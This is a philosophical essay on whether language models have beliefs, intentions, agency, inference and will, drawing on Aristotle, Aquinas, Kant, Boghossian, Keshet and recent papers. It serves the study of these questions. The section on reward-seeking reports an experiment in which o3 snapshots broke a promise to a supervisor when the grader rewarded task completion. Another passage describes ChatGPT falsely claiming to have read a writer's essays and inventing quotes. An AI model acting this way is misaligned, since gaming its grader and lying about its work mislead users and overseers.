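- **Conclusion.** The justification for saying that ChatGPT answered is therefore also a justification for saying that it has these beliefs and intentions. Cappelen and Dever conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

Cappelen and Dever answer the objection that people who say "ChatGPT answered" are speaking loosely by arguing that such talk lacks the usual marks of loose speech. Someone who says at 3:02 that it is three o'clock will correct this if pressed, can use words like "exactly" to signal greater precision, and could say something more accurate. The time 3:02 is also close to three o'clock on a scale. Talk of a chatbot's answers has no obvious counterpart to that scale, and it is hard to say what the more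 precise statement would be. The argument is strong for "answered" but weaker for "understood", since some users do back down and say "well, it doesn't really understand".

Another objection is that users only pretend that a model's reply is an answer, as a child pretends that a broomstick is a horse. But a child can stop the game or decide that the horse is now a donkey. Cappelen and Dever argue that users cannot simply stop taking the reply as an answer or decide what it says. This is a good argument against pretence, but the appearance of an answer could still be an illusion, just as two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows that they are the same length.

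In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) challenge the inference that a model has a mind because it answers questions. They agree that when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, but they argue that this requires no beliefs, intentions or rational agency in Claude. If they are right, a text can answer a question even if nothing that produced it has the mental states a human answerer would have.

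In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT praised the essays, said it had read every word and quoted lines from them. But it had not retrieved the essays, and the lines were not in them. Cappelen and Dever could reply that people also bluff about what they have read, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. Even so, Guinzburg's experience suggests that people relying on everyday observation are better at judging whether a reply fits the question than at judging what produced it.

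### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Representationalists hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that meet conditions drawn from several philosophical theories of representation. These conditions require the states to carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as evolution or training.

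Researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to test what information that activity contains. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. Their probes used the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

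This does not show that the model uses the information. The list of moves determines the position, so a probe could in principle recover the moves from the activity and work out the position itself. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity so that it encoded a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position, which is good evidence that it had been using that representation. The same test works on ordinary language. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing an internal state from plural to singular makes "apple" the more probable word, the model was using that state to track number.

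Structure is how the representations relate to one another. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 examples matching names for shades of red to numerical colour values, and it could then find values for shades of blue. It had apparently learned from text how the colours are related, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to the numbers.

There is even some evidence that models plan. Researchers who traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that, when writing poetry, it activated candidate rhyming words before writing the line that would end with one. The model settled on a word in advance, and that word shaped how it wrote the line, as an intention would, although the plan covered only a single line.

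Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because beliefs and desires must also guide action stably. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. If a state representing that a museum is closed on Mondays affects the model's answer under one wording of the prompt but not another, it is hard to call that state a belief.

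Attempts to detect beliefs directly have been less successful than the Othello probes. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) on probes trained to tell whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had probably picked up on something that often accompanies truth in the training examples, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

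### Agency without desire

Patrick Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but systems trained by supervised learning are not. Both kinds of system learn to match outputs to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, their value as steps towards a goal. For example, a robot trained by reinforcement learning can learn to walk away from a locked door to fetch the key, although walking away earns no reward in itself.

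Butlin later applied this idea to language models in *The Agency in Language Agents*. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* give the criterion that something is an agent if and only if sensitivity to instrumental value can explain some of its outputs. An agent must change in response to information about its goals, in a way that makes it more likely to achieve them over several steps. An image classifier fails this test, as does a device that is useful only because its designers foresaw every situation.

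On this criterion, a chatbot that has only been pretrained is a borderline case. A chatbot trained on human feedback qualifies, though its training rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. The clearest case is Reflexion, a type of agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses the lessons in later ones. The characters of Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues (2023), also qualify. Software gives each of the 25 characters a stored memory and a list of goals, and repeatedly prompts a language model for the character's next action.

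But Butlin argues that having a goal is not enough for desire, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds. He sees nothing good about doing so, and the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. It combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on radios.

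Butlin therefore adds two conditions. The system must select its actions by practical reasoning, a process that counts as successful only if the actions serve the goals. It must also acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together, for example by giving up a goal that keeps frustrating the others. Whether language models meet the first condition depends on what they have learned in training, which is not yet known. The Smallville characters fail the second because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

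Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini disagree, arguing that language agents have beliefs and desires according to almost every leading theory of mind. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* describes how such agents make plans to pursue their desires and update those plans in light of their beliefs. Butlin's conditions may also describe typical human desires better than desire in general. An addict's craving can conflict with everything else the addict wants, yet most people would still call it a desire.

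### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a belief and a goal together produce a system's behaviour, changing the belief should change the behaviour in a predictable direction. The effect should also depend on whose wishes the belief is about. For example, a student who wants to please the teacher will write differently after learning the teacher's tastes, but not after learning the caretaker's tastes.

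Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested language models in this way for reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is usually the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. As long as it rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks high scores behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want.

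The researchers therefore taught models that these parties disagreed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which, for example, the grader preferred one way of building a list in Python and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI systems responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests.

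If f is one of the two coding styles, the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where R is the share of a copy's programs that use f. A model that aims to please the grader should have a large positive gap, and one that aims to please users should have a negative gap. If a model merely has a habit of using one style, or has become more likely to use any style it has read about, the gap should be close to zero, because both copies read equally about both styles.

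The researchers applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, taken during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues then moved from coding style to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

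| What the documents taught | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Percentages near 0 or 100 have little room to move, so for coding style the researchers also compared log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the gap in the table is about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. The late snapshot broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as before reading any of the documents. One would expect this if it already assumed that finished tasks earned high scores.

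A complication in the preliminary experiments also fits the belief-and-goal explanation. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that European law preferred a certain coding style. The model adopted the style and wrote in its reasoning that the leadership must want to follow the law. People also connect a new fact to an existing goal through a further belief. This behavior made it harder to measure whom the model was trying to please, so the main experiments set two parties against each other.

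As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target. On three other evaluations, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

These results are strong evidence against the view that the late snapshot's behaviour consisted only of fixed habits, because what it did depended on what it had learned about one particular party. They also give some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind a model's unstable outputs. A model that keeps its promises in one condition and breaks them in another may be pursuing a high score in both, even though it looks erratic.

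The evidence comes from one training run, though, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The study also does not establish whether the models desired high scores in Butlin's sense. The tendency developed under a shared reward signal, so it comes closer to meeting his conditions than the Smallville characters' fixed goals do, but the experiments did not test whether the models revise goals that conflict.

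Evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This resembles the Othello intervention, but the edited state concerned who was judging the model's work.

### Can a model without memory have plans?

Intentions in Bratman's sense belong to plans that last over time. *Agents and Philosophy* describes these plans as partial, meaning they leave details for later, and hierarchical, meaning they contain smaller plans. A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, and without added memory it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. It therefore seems unable to carry a plan made on Monday through to Thursday.

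Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another instance wrote yesterday. Such an agent would be short-lived, but Bratman's account sets no minimum lifespan. A coding agent may write a list of steps, work through it for hours and fill in the details as it goes, so its plan is partial, hierarchical and extended in time. It is also committed to the plan if it sticks to it unless it has good reason to reconsider. Researchers could test this by offering it tempting but pointless alternatives halfway through.

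Developers can also add memory to a model. In Smallville, a character with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event over many calls to the language model. If the character had an intention, it belonged to the model together with its stored goals and memories, because the model alone kept nothing between calls.

A tendency learned in training persists across conversations because it is in the model's weights. The late o3 snapshot, for example, carried its sensitivity to the grader into every new conversation. This tendency is something like a goal, but it is not a plan, because it includes no decision about what to do and when. The objection therefore shows that a chatbot without memory has no plans that outlast a conversation, but not that it lacks intentions within one.

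### Is a thermostat an agent too?

One can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20°C, believes it is colder, and turns on the heating for that reason. Critics say that if the intentional stance fits a thermostat, the fact that it also fits a language model shows very little.

Dennett accepted that the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, but that difference is very large. Saying what a thermostat wants predicts no more than saying "it switches on below 20°C", whereas a programmer has no comparably simple rule for predicting what a coding agent will do. A thermostat also cannot learn that opening a window would cool the room faster, and it cannot register that its owner now prefers 18°C unless someone turns the dial. The late o3 snapshot read documents about a grader's preferences and changed how it wrote programs and whether it kept a promise.

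Other accounts of agency exclude the thermostat. It fails Butlin's criterion because it never gets better at reaching its goal, and works only because its designers knew how to control a heater. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for keeping their representations coherent, and a thermostat with a single temperature reading has nothing to keep coherent. Shea also distinguishes accounts that find representations in patterns of behaviour from those that require real internal states. The Othello interventions matter more for the second kind, for which successful prediction is not enough.

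Dennett later wanted more than successful prediction. According to *Desire homuncularism*, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds must be built from parts with simpler forms of caring and agency of their own. Living cells may be such parts, but it is far from clear that the units of a neural network are. On this view, the intentional stance could be the best way to predict what a coding agent will do even if the agent has no mind.

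## The case that generating text is neither choosing nor deliberating

A programmer can predict what a coding agent will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and still doubt that it has any. Keshet accepts that such predictions are useful but denies that they make the system an agent. On his account, a language model that takes the $100 gamble produces text about a choice but does not make one.

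His argument is about moral responsibility, and it rests on four premises:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. An agent can commit itself only if its thoughts mean something to it and it can regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent with both capacities has the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Systems that use the transformer, the network design behind most language models, have neither capacity.

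Keshet concludes that responsibility for a model's output stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it.

A promise is an example of what Keshet means by commitment. A person who promises to return a book by Friday understands the promise as binding. If they still have the book on Saturday, they can see that they have failed, and they can admit it or argue that the promise no longer held. Keshet requires only that they act for reasons and can answer for what they do, so their decision may still be caused and predictable. Normal adults meet this standard, so most of the dispute is about whether language models fall short of it.

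### Meaning for the system and meaning for its users

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a thought is about something. Someone who looks into a yard and thinks "there is a dog" has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls the person's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he classes language models with the thermometer.

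The case rests partly on an argument that John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and receive good answers, yet the person in the room understands none of it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad added in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect with the world, and compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

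Many models now process images and sound as well as text. Keshet answers that they still rely heavily on text and often describe things that are not in the picture. This point is weaker than Searle's because it concerns how well current models use images, which better engineering could fix.

The comparison with the thermometer depends on the assumption that a network's internal state can be wrong only by somebody else's standard. Millière and Buckner describe how it could be wrong by its own standard. Flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's nervous system. Many philosophers say this state means "fly", because evolution preserved it for its role in catching flies. On this view, the frog misrepresents what is there when a bee triggers the state. If the state meant whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong.

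Training also preserves some internal states and removes others. Pretraining selects states that help predict text, so their function may concern only text. But Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that training on human preferences also selects states that help produce accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. Researchers could look for misrepresentation by editing a network's internal states. If a model gives a singular subject a plural verb, and changing its internal state from plural to singular corrects the verb, the model had probably misrepresented the subject as plural.

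Keshet can reply that people supplied the standard of accuracy, but parents and teachers also supply most of a child's standards, so the origin of a standard does not settle whose it is now. His better reply is that a state with a function may still mean nothing to the system that has it. But he does not say what would make a state meaningful to a system, so it is hard to check whether a network's states mean anything to it.

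One possible criterion is having something at stake. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium continually produces its own parts, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. ChatGPT does not maintain itself, and its developers chose the measure of error used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that it is not an autonomous agent, though they allow that software which feeds a model's output back into it makes the model more of a source of what it does.

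This gives "meaningful to the system" a definite sense but does not fit easily with the rest of Keshet's argument. A bacterium has something at stake but makes no promises, so having a stake is not sufficient for commitment. A defender of Keshet would still have to show that a stake is necessary.

### What random selection adds

Keshet argues that when a model answers the same question differently on different runs, the variation comes from randomness and does not show that the model chooses among alternatives. A roulette wheel could also have stopped at another number, even though it makes no decisions.

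This is a good answer to anyone who infers choice from variation, but it is not evidence that models do not choose. Keshet lists greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, as one way of producing output. Switching to it removes the randomness, but the network still computes the same scores from any given text. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) compares adjusting the temperature to wiring electrodes into someone's brain so that doing sums makes them think of food. The electrodes change what the person thinks next but reveal nothing about how the person thought before.

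A random step at the end also doesn't cancel authorship that was already there. Someone who rejects three job offers for good reasons, finds the last two equally attractive and tosses a coin has still chosen a job and can answer for taking it. If the network gives the gamble a probability of 0.9, authorship depends on how it arrived at that number, before any sampling.

### Reasoning models and the claim that they only predict tokens

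Keshet extends the denial to reasoning models. Some systems generate several solutions and select one, but he argues that they select by probability, by agreement among the solutions or by an external score. None of these methods requires the system to recognise a reason as a reason.

His description fits some methods well. Suppose a system generates five paragraphs about the $100 gamble, three in favour and two against, and returns the majority verdict. The software that counts the votes would return the same verdict even if the three paragraphs in favour were nonsense. A single stretch of written reasoning is a harder case, because its content can affect the probability of every later token. If the model writes that the $5 is the user's bus fare and then advises against the gamble, mentioning the fare may have changed the verdict, and experiments can test whether it did.

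Keshet's general answer is that one mechanism produces both the steps and the final choice, generating tokens according to learned statistical patterns. He comes close to the redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a system does nothing but predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn from the correct preceding tokens and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, the stage that produces reasoning models, in which a model learns from its own sampled attempts.

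Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine arguments that use a model's origins or workings to explain away its apparent mind. Some of these arguments hold that mental explanations are superfluous because token prediction already explains the answers that look like reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues say that such an argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental explanation is better.

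Many arguments that a system predicts tokens rather than reasons fail to show that the two explanations compete. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. A system might predict these tokens by reasoning, just as a person reasons by means of neurons. Explaining a model's output only as token prediction is also often less informative. "It predicts tokens" fits anything a model might output, while the hypothesis that a model can track what other people believe implies that it should pass new tests of that ability.

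Other arguments try to rule out a mental explanation altogether. Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that a model's text cannot express communicative intent because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model trained on human preferences may well learn to represent what people want and mean. Keshet's argument is mostly of this kind, since he holds that transformers lack something that agency requires. The tests for superfluous explanations therefore do not refute it, but he still has to show that agency does require it and that models lack it.

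Even if a model does more than predict tokens, it may not reason. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models succeed at inference across many subjects, and that even choosing which piece of training text to repeat would be an extremely difficult inference problem. But Gottlieb and colleagues point out that human vision also solves difficult inference problems. When a person sees a chair, the visual system solves the problem and the person has not inferred anything. Deciding whether a model infers therefore requires an account of what makes an inference the thinker's own.

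### The taking condition

Boghossian (2019) develops such an account in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* by comparing inference with association. Someone wakes up, remembers that it rained heavily all night, and concludes that the streets are full of puddles. Whenever a gloomy person notices how much fun he is having, he thinks about how much suffering there is in the world. In both cases the content of one thought leads to another thought, but only the first person has inferred anything.

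According to Boghossian, the gloomy person who thinks about having fun and then about suffering is not making an inference, because the person does not take the first thought to support the second. His taking condition says that someone who infers q from p must take p to support q, and must draw the conclusion q for that reason. Having fun is no evidence of suffering, but that alone would not rule out an inference, since people often reason badly by inferring things from premises that do not support them.

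The condition also explains why people are responsible for their reasoning but not for their associations. One could imagine a creature wired to move directly from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The theorem follows from the axioms, but an ordinary thinker cannot see that without the proof. The creature makes the transition reliably because it is built to, without working anything out.

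A language model may move from "the expected value is $10" to "take the gamble" because training made that conclusion probable after such a premise, without representing the premise as supporting the conclusion. The word "so" between them is only weak evidence that the model represents this support. In a person's speech, "so" normally signals that the speaker takes the premise to support what follows, but a network can learn where to put the word from human writing.

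### The argument that models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They classify a transition between two mental states by what can directly change it. In extinction, a dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell stops expecting it after hearing the bell many times without food. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. If only these methods change the transition, and giving reasons does not, the transition is associative.

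They find the same two methods in training. A toy model that has seen only "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", but will gradually stop if pretraining continues on Wikipedia. They classify this as extinction. If human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", a model stops producing it, which they classify as counterconditioning.

Conversation is the difficult case for this argument, because a user can apparently change a model's answer by giving it a reason. A model shown the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 can also continue with 4 → 9, and Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look much like association. They reply that the network's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a model's beliefs are stored in its weights, a user who tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas cannot give it that belief, so the model cannot act on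 that belief as its reason.

That reply is doubtful. The weights of the network trained on Othello moves did not change while it updated and used its representation of the board. Some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories, yet they can reason from what someone has just told them. A state that lasts only for a conversation may be too brief to count as a standing belief, but it might still serve as a premise.

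Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT does not think at all. They hold that a thinker must be mostly rational, and that a model's beliefs, if it had any, would concern patterns of words and would not support its conclusions about the world. Gottlieb and colleagues do not go that far. They answer that a teacher who marks a student's inference as incorrect still regards it as an inference, so a system that reasoned badly would still be a thinker.

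### Does the taking condition ask too much of people?

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that the condition excludes much ordinary reasoning. Someone who thinks "my keys are in my bag or my jacket, and they're not in my jacket" concludes that they are in the bag. If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, this person needs a concept of support, but young children and animals seem to reason without one. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss Cameron Buckner's example of lions that normally leave giraffes alone but have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them. Buckner counts a lioness's decision to attack as an inference from the similarity between this situation and earlier ones.

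Boghossian replies that taking need not be slow or explicit. The person reaches the conclusion about the puddles immediately, but reaching it is still something they do and can answer for. Nobody is responsible in this way for seeing two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion. This is a fair defence of quick adult reasoning, but it is less convincing for the lioness, whom nobody holds responsible for her conclusions.

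The condition may also lead to a regress, which Lewis Carroll described in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts two premises of a simple geometrical proof but not its conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion is true. The Tortoise agrees but still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise linking all three to the conclusion, and so on without end. If taking were a belief that worked as an extra premise, every inference would need infinitely many premises.

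The same regress limits what a model's text can prove. If the assistant adds the sentence "the higher expected value supports taking the gamble", one can still ask whether the model reached its answer because it took that sentence as support. Adding more sentences does not settle the question, and the same is true of a person's written reasoning.

Taking must therefore be something other than an extra premise, but it is hard to say what. According to McHugh and Way, Boghossian concludes, partly from such problems, that inference is primitive and cannot be analysed in other terms. If so, it is unclear what evidence could show whether a network meets the condition. McHugh and Way think a weaker requirement may be enough, because someone can treat premises as support without representing them as support, much as one can treat a floor as solid without thinking about its solidity.

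Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Inferential Transitions* offers a more testable alternative, on which a rule built into a system's architecture is enough for an implicit kind of taking. The rule must apply because of the structure of the thoughts, whatever they are about. "If it is F then it is G; it is F; so it is G" works equally well for chairs and couches. On this account, a language model would infer if it had such rules and language-like internal states for them to operate on, and researchers can investigate whether it does. Boghossian would object that a built-in rule does not make the thinker responsible for following it. The choice between the two accounts therefore depends largely on whether inference requires that responsibility.

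### Giving reasons as undertaking commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom treats being answerable as central to giving reasons, but he locates it in public exchanges rather than in a private act of taking. On his view, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can hold them to. They may also be entitled to the assertion, and can lose that entitlement if the assertion conflicts with something else they have said. What they are committed to depends on the background. Calling a berry red normally commits the speaker to its being ripe if it is a raspberry, but unripe if it is a blackberry.

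In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied this standard to an answer that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave in November 2025 about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can comfort lonely people. It also named risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy, and concluded that governments should regulate the products rather than ban them.

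Muhammad then asked Claude to reconsider in more critical terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that companies might exploit loneliness for profit but kept its conclusion, comparing AI companions with social media and dating apps. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate their users, the appeal to free choice is weaker. Claude neither revised that appeal nor explained why such exploitation warrants regulation rather than a ban.

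In a final prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged a "significant tension" with its earlier answer and said that severe, widespread harm would make a ban easier to defend. It did not say that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational agent would revise its view but did not clearly revise its own.

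One conversation with two follow-up questions is weak evidence about language models in general. The last step is also open to challenge, because someone asked to assume a finding can reasonably say what would follow if it were true without retracting anything. Claude's failure to connect manipulation with free choice is a better example of an unrevised commitment, but people often make the same mistake.

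Muhammad responds to the comparison with people by arguing that others can correct a person's lapses. A colleague can remind someone next week of what they said, and the person can accept that it binds them. Muhammad argues that readers of Claude's answers have to supply this continuity themselves. Keshet similarly complains that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as authoritative.

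This difference depends partly on how people build and use the systems. A model's earlier statements remain in its input during a conversation, and added memory can carry them into later conversations. Muhammad notes that people already cite AI output in court filings and medical records. But when lawyers cite cases that a chatbot invented, judges warn the lawyers, not the chatbot. On Brandom's account, a system cannot give reasons until it is part of a practice in which people hold it to what it says. People could change their practice to include models, but no agreement among people would give a model the intrinsic intentionality that Keshet requires.

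### The premises that carry the disagreement

Even if Keshet is right about moral responsibility, models may still choose. A toddler who points to one of two biscuits has chosen it, and most people would say the same of a dog that goes to one of two bowls, although neither is morally responsible for the choice. Keshet can conclude that sampling is not choosing only by adding the premise that every choice requires the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. An economist would reject that premise, and so would many philosophers who think that animals act.

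The premise is more plausible for deliberation, because weighing considerations means treating them as counting for or against something. Grzankowski and colleagues defend attributing beliefs, desires and knowledge to language models, provided these states are understood in an undemanding way. But they place rational deliberation and moral agency, like consciousness, among the states that may demand much more, such as a richly integrated mind. So one can agree with them that a model believes the gamble is worth $10 and still agree with Keshet that it did not deliberate about taking it.

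The remaining dispute is about what it takes to recognise a reason. On an undemanding view, a model recognises the bus fare as a reason if the fare changes its choice in the right way across many situations, which experiments can establish. Keshet and Boghossian also require the model to grasp that the fare counts against gambling. Neither says what would show that a network grasps this, so better performance alone is unlikely to change their minds.

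## What having a will would require

A person can recognise a good reason and still not act on it. Philosophers traditionally call the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises the will, and they disagree about what it consists of.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a message asking a friend for $500 and promising to repay it by Friday, but mentions that they don't intend to repay it. The assistant declines and writes that nobody should make a promise they don't mean to keep. A decent person might have done the same and given the same reason. Whether the assistant willed the refusal depends on what a will is. Aristotle and Aquinas tie it to desire, Kant to acting on principles, and many compatibilists to control that responds to reasons.

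### Aristotle: no choice without desire

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines choice as deliberate desire for something in one's own power. A person wants an end, such as health, and deliberates by reasoning back from it to a step they can take now, such as going for a walk. On his account, thought alone does not produce action, so someone who knew exactly how to get healthy but had no wish to be healthy would not go for the walk.

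The assistant's refusal includes some reasoning that the promise would be false, that nobody should make false promises, and that the assistant therefore should not help. A person who reasoned this way and then refused would also want something, perhaps to be honest or to protect the friend. If nothing in the assistant functions as such a desire, then on Aristotle's account it reached a conclusion about promises but did not choose anything.

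It is unclear how much of Aristotle's psychology a desire requires. In *On the Soul*, he links desire to perception, because a creature that perceives also feels pleasure and pain and wants what is pleasant. There is no good evidence that language models feel pleasure or pain. But Aristotle also recognised a rational desire, usually translated as "wish", for what seems good. Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, could count any state as a wish if it reliably moves a system towards an end. The o3 snapshots that Højmark and colleagues studied may have had such a state, since their behaviour depended on what they had learned about the grader's preferences. An Aristotelian can answer that a state can steer behaviour towards an end that does not seem good to anyone, as when a man turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so.

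Aristotle also distinguishes doing the right thing from doing it as a virtuous person would. Someone who knows no grammar can still write a grammatical sentence by luck or from dictation. An honest act shows the virtue of honesty only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and does it from a settled character.

Researchers can look for signs of the last two. If the refusal comes from something like a settled character, it should persist when the user rewords the request or begs. If the assistant refuses for the sake of honesty, it should still refuse after learning that its grader rewards compliance. In a similar test, the late o3 snapshot rarely kept its promise unless it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that it did not keep the promise for honesty's sake. A model trained to be honest might do better.

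### Aquinas and the Vatican: an appetite for the good

Thomas Aquinas, who developed Aristotle's account in the thirteenth century, held that everything has inclinations. A stone tends to fall without being aware of anything. A sheep runs from a wolf because it instinctively perceives the wolf as dangerous. A human being can also understand that something is good and be drawn to it for that reason. Aquinas calls this inclination the will, or rational appetite.

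Aquinas's account of free choice follows from this. The sheep judges by instinct and can reach only one verdict, whereas a person can compare options. For example, drafting the message would help the user but wrong the friend. Nothing a person can choose in ordinary life is good in every respect, so a person can dwell on what is good or bad about an option, and neither compels the will. Aquinas thought that people cannot help wanting happiness but are free in how they pursue it.

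The assistant may be like the sheep, refusing because certain patterns of words trigger a refusal. Or it may represent both the benefit to the user and the harm to the friend, and weigh them. Experiments could help distinguish these possibilities, but even real weighing would not be enough for Aquinas. He argued that the intellect can grasp universals, such as justice in general, only because it is not the activity of any bodily organ. If he is right, no arrangement of computer chips can have an intellect, or the will that depends on one.

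The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, draws on this tradition. It takes from Aquinas the distinction between intellect, which grasps a truth directly, and reason, which works towards a judgement step by step. When it calls human beings "rational", it includes willing, loving, choosing and desiring as well as knowing. AI, by contrast, performs tasks using data and computational logic. The note quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, while human beings can also decide in their hearts. On this view, the assistant made a technical choice to decline, and moral responsibility rests with the people who built and used it.

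The note's arguments vary in strength. It stresses that human intelligence develops through bodily experience, emotion and relationships, which AI lacks. This may explain how people come to understand what is good, but Aquinas did not think that a will requires a body, since he attributed one to God and to angels. The Vatican also writes that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves open whether a better system could. A later papal encyclical rules this out, stating that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience that tells good from evil, according to the passage quoted in Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Such a general claim needs something like Aquinas's argument about the intellect, which experiments on language models cannot test.

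Someone who rejects the argument can still hold that a will is an inclination guided by an understanding of the good. They would then need to know whether the assistant understands what is wrong with deceiving the friend, or only recognises a type of request that its training discouraged.

### Kant: acting on the idea of a law

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act on its idea of a law. He identifies this ability with having a will. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it acts on an idea of the law, whereas a stone falls according to the law of gravity without any idea of that law.

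The assistant's refusal could resemble either case. Training may have made the assistant likely to refuse requests of this kind and then usually state a moral principle. Alternatively, the network may represent the principle, and that representation may have produced the refusal. Researchers can investigate by altering the representation and seeing whether the assistant still refuses.

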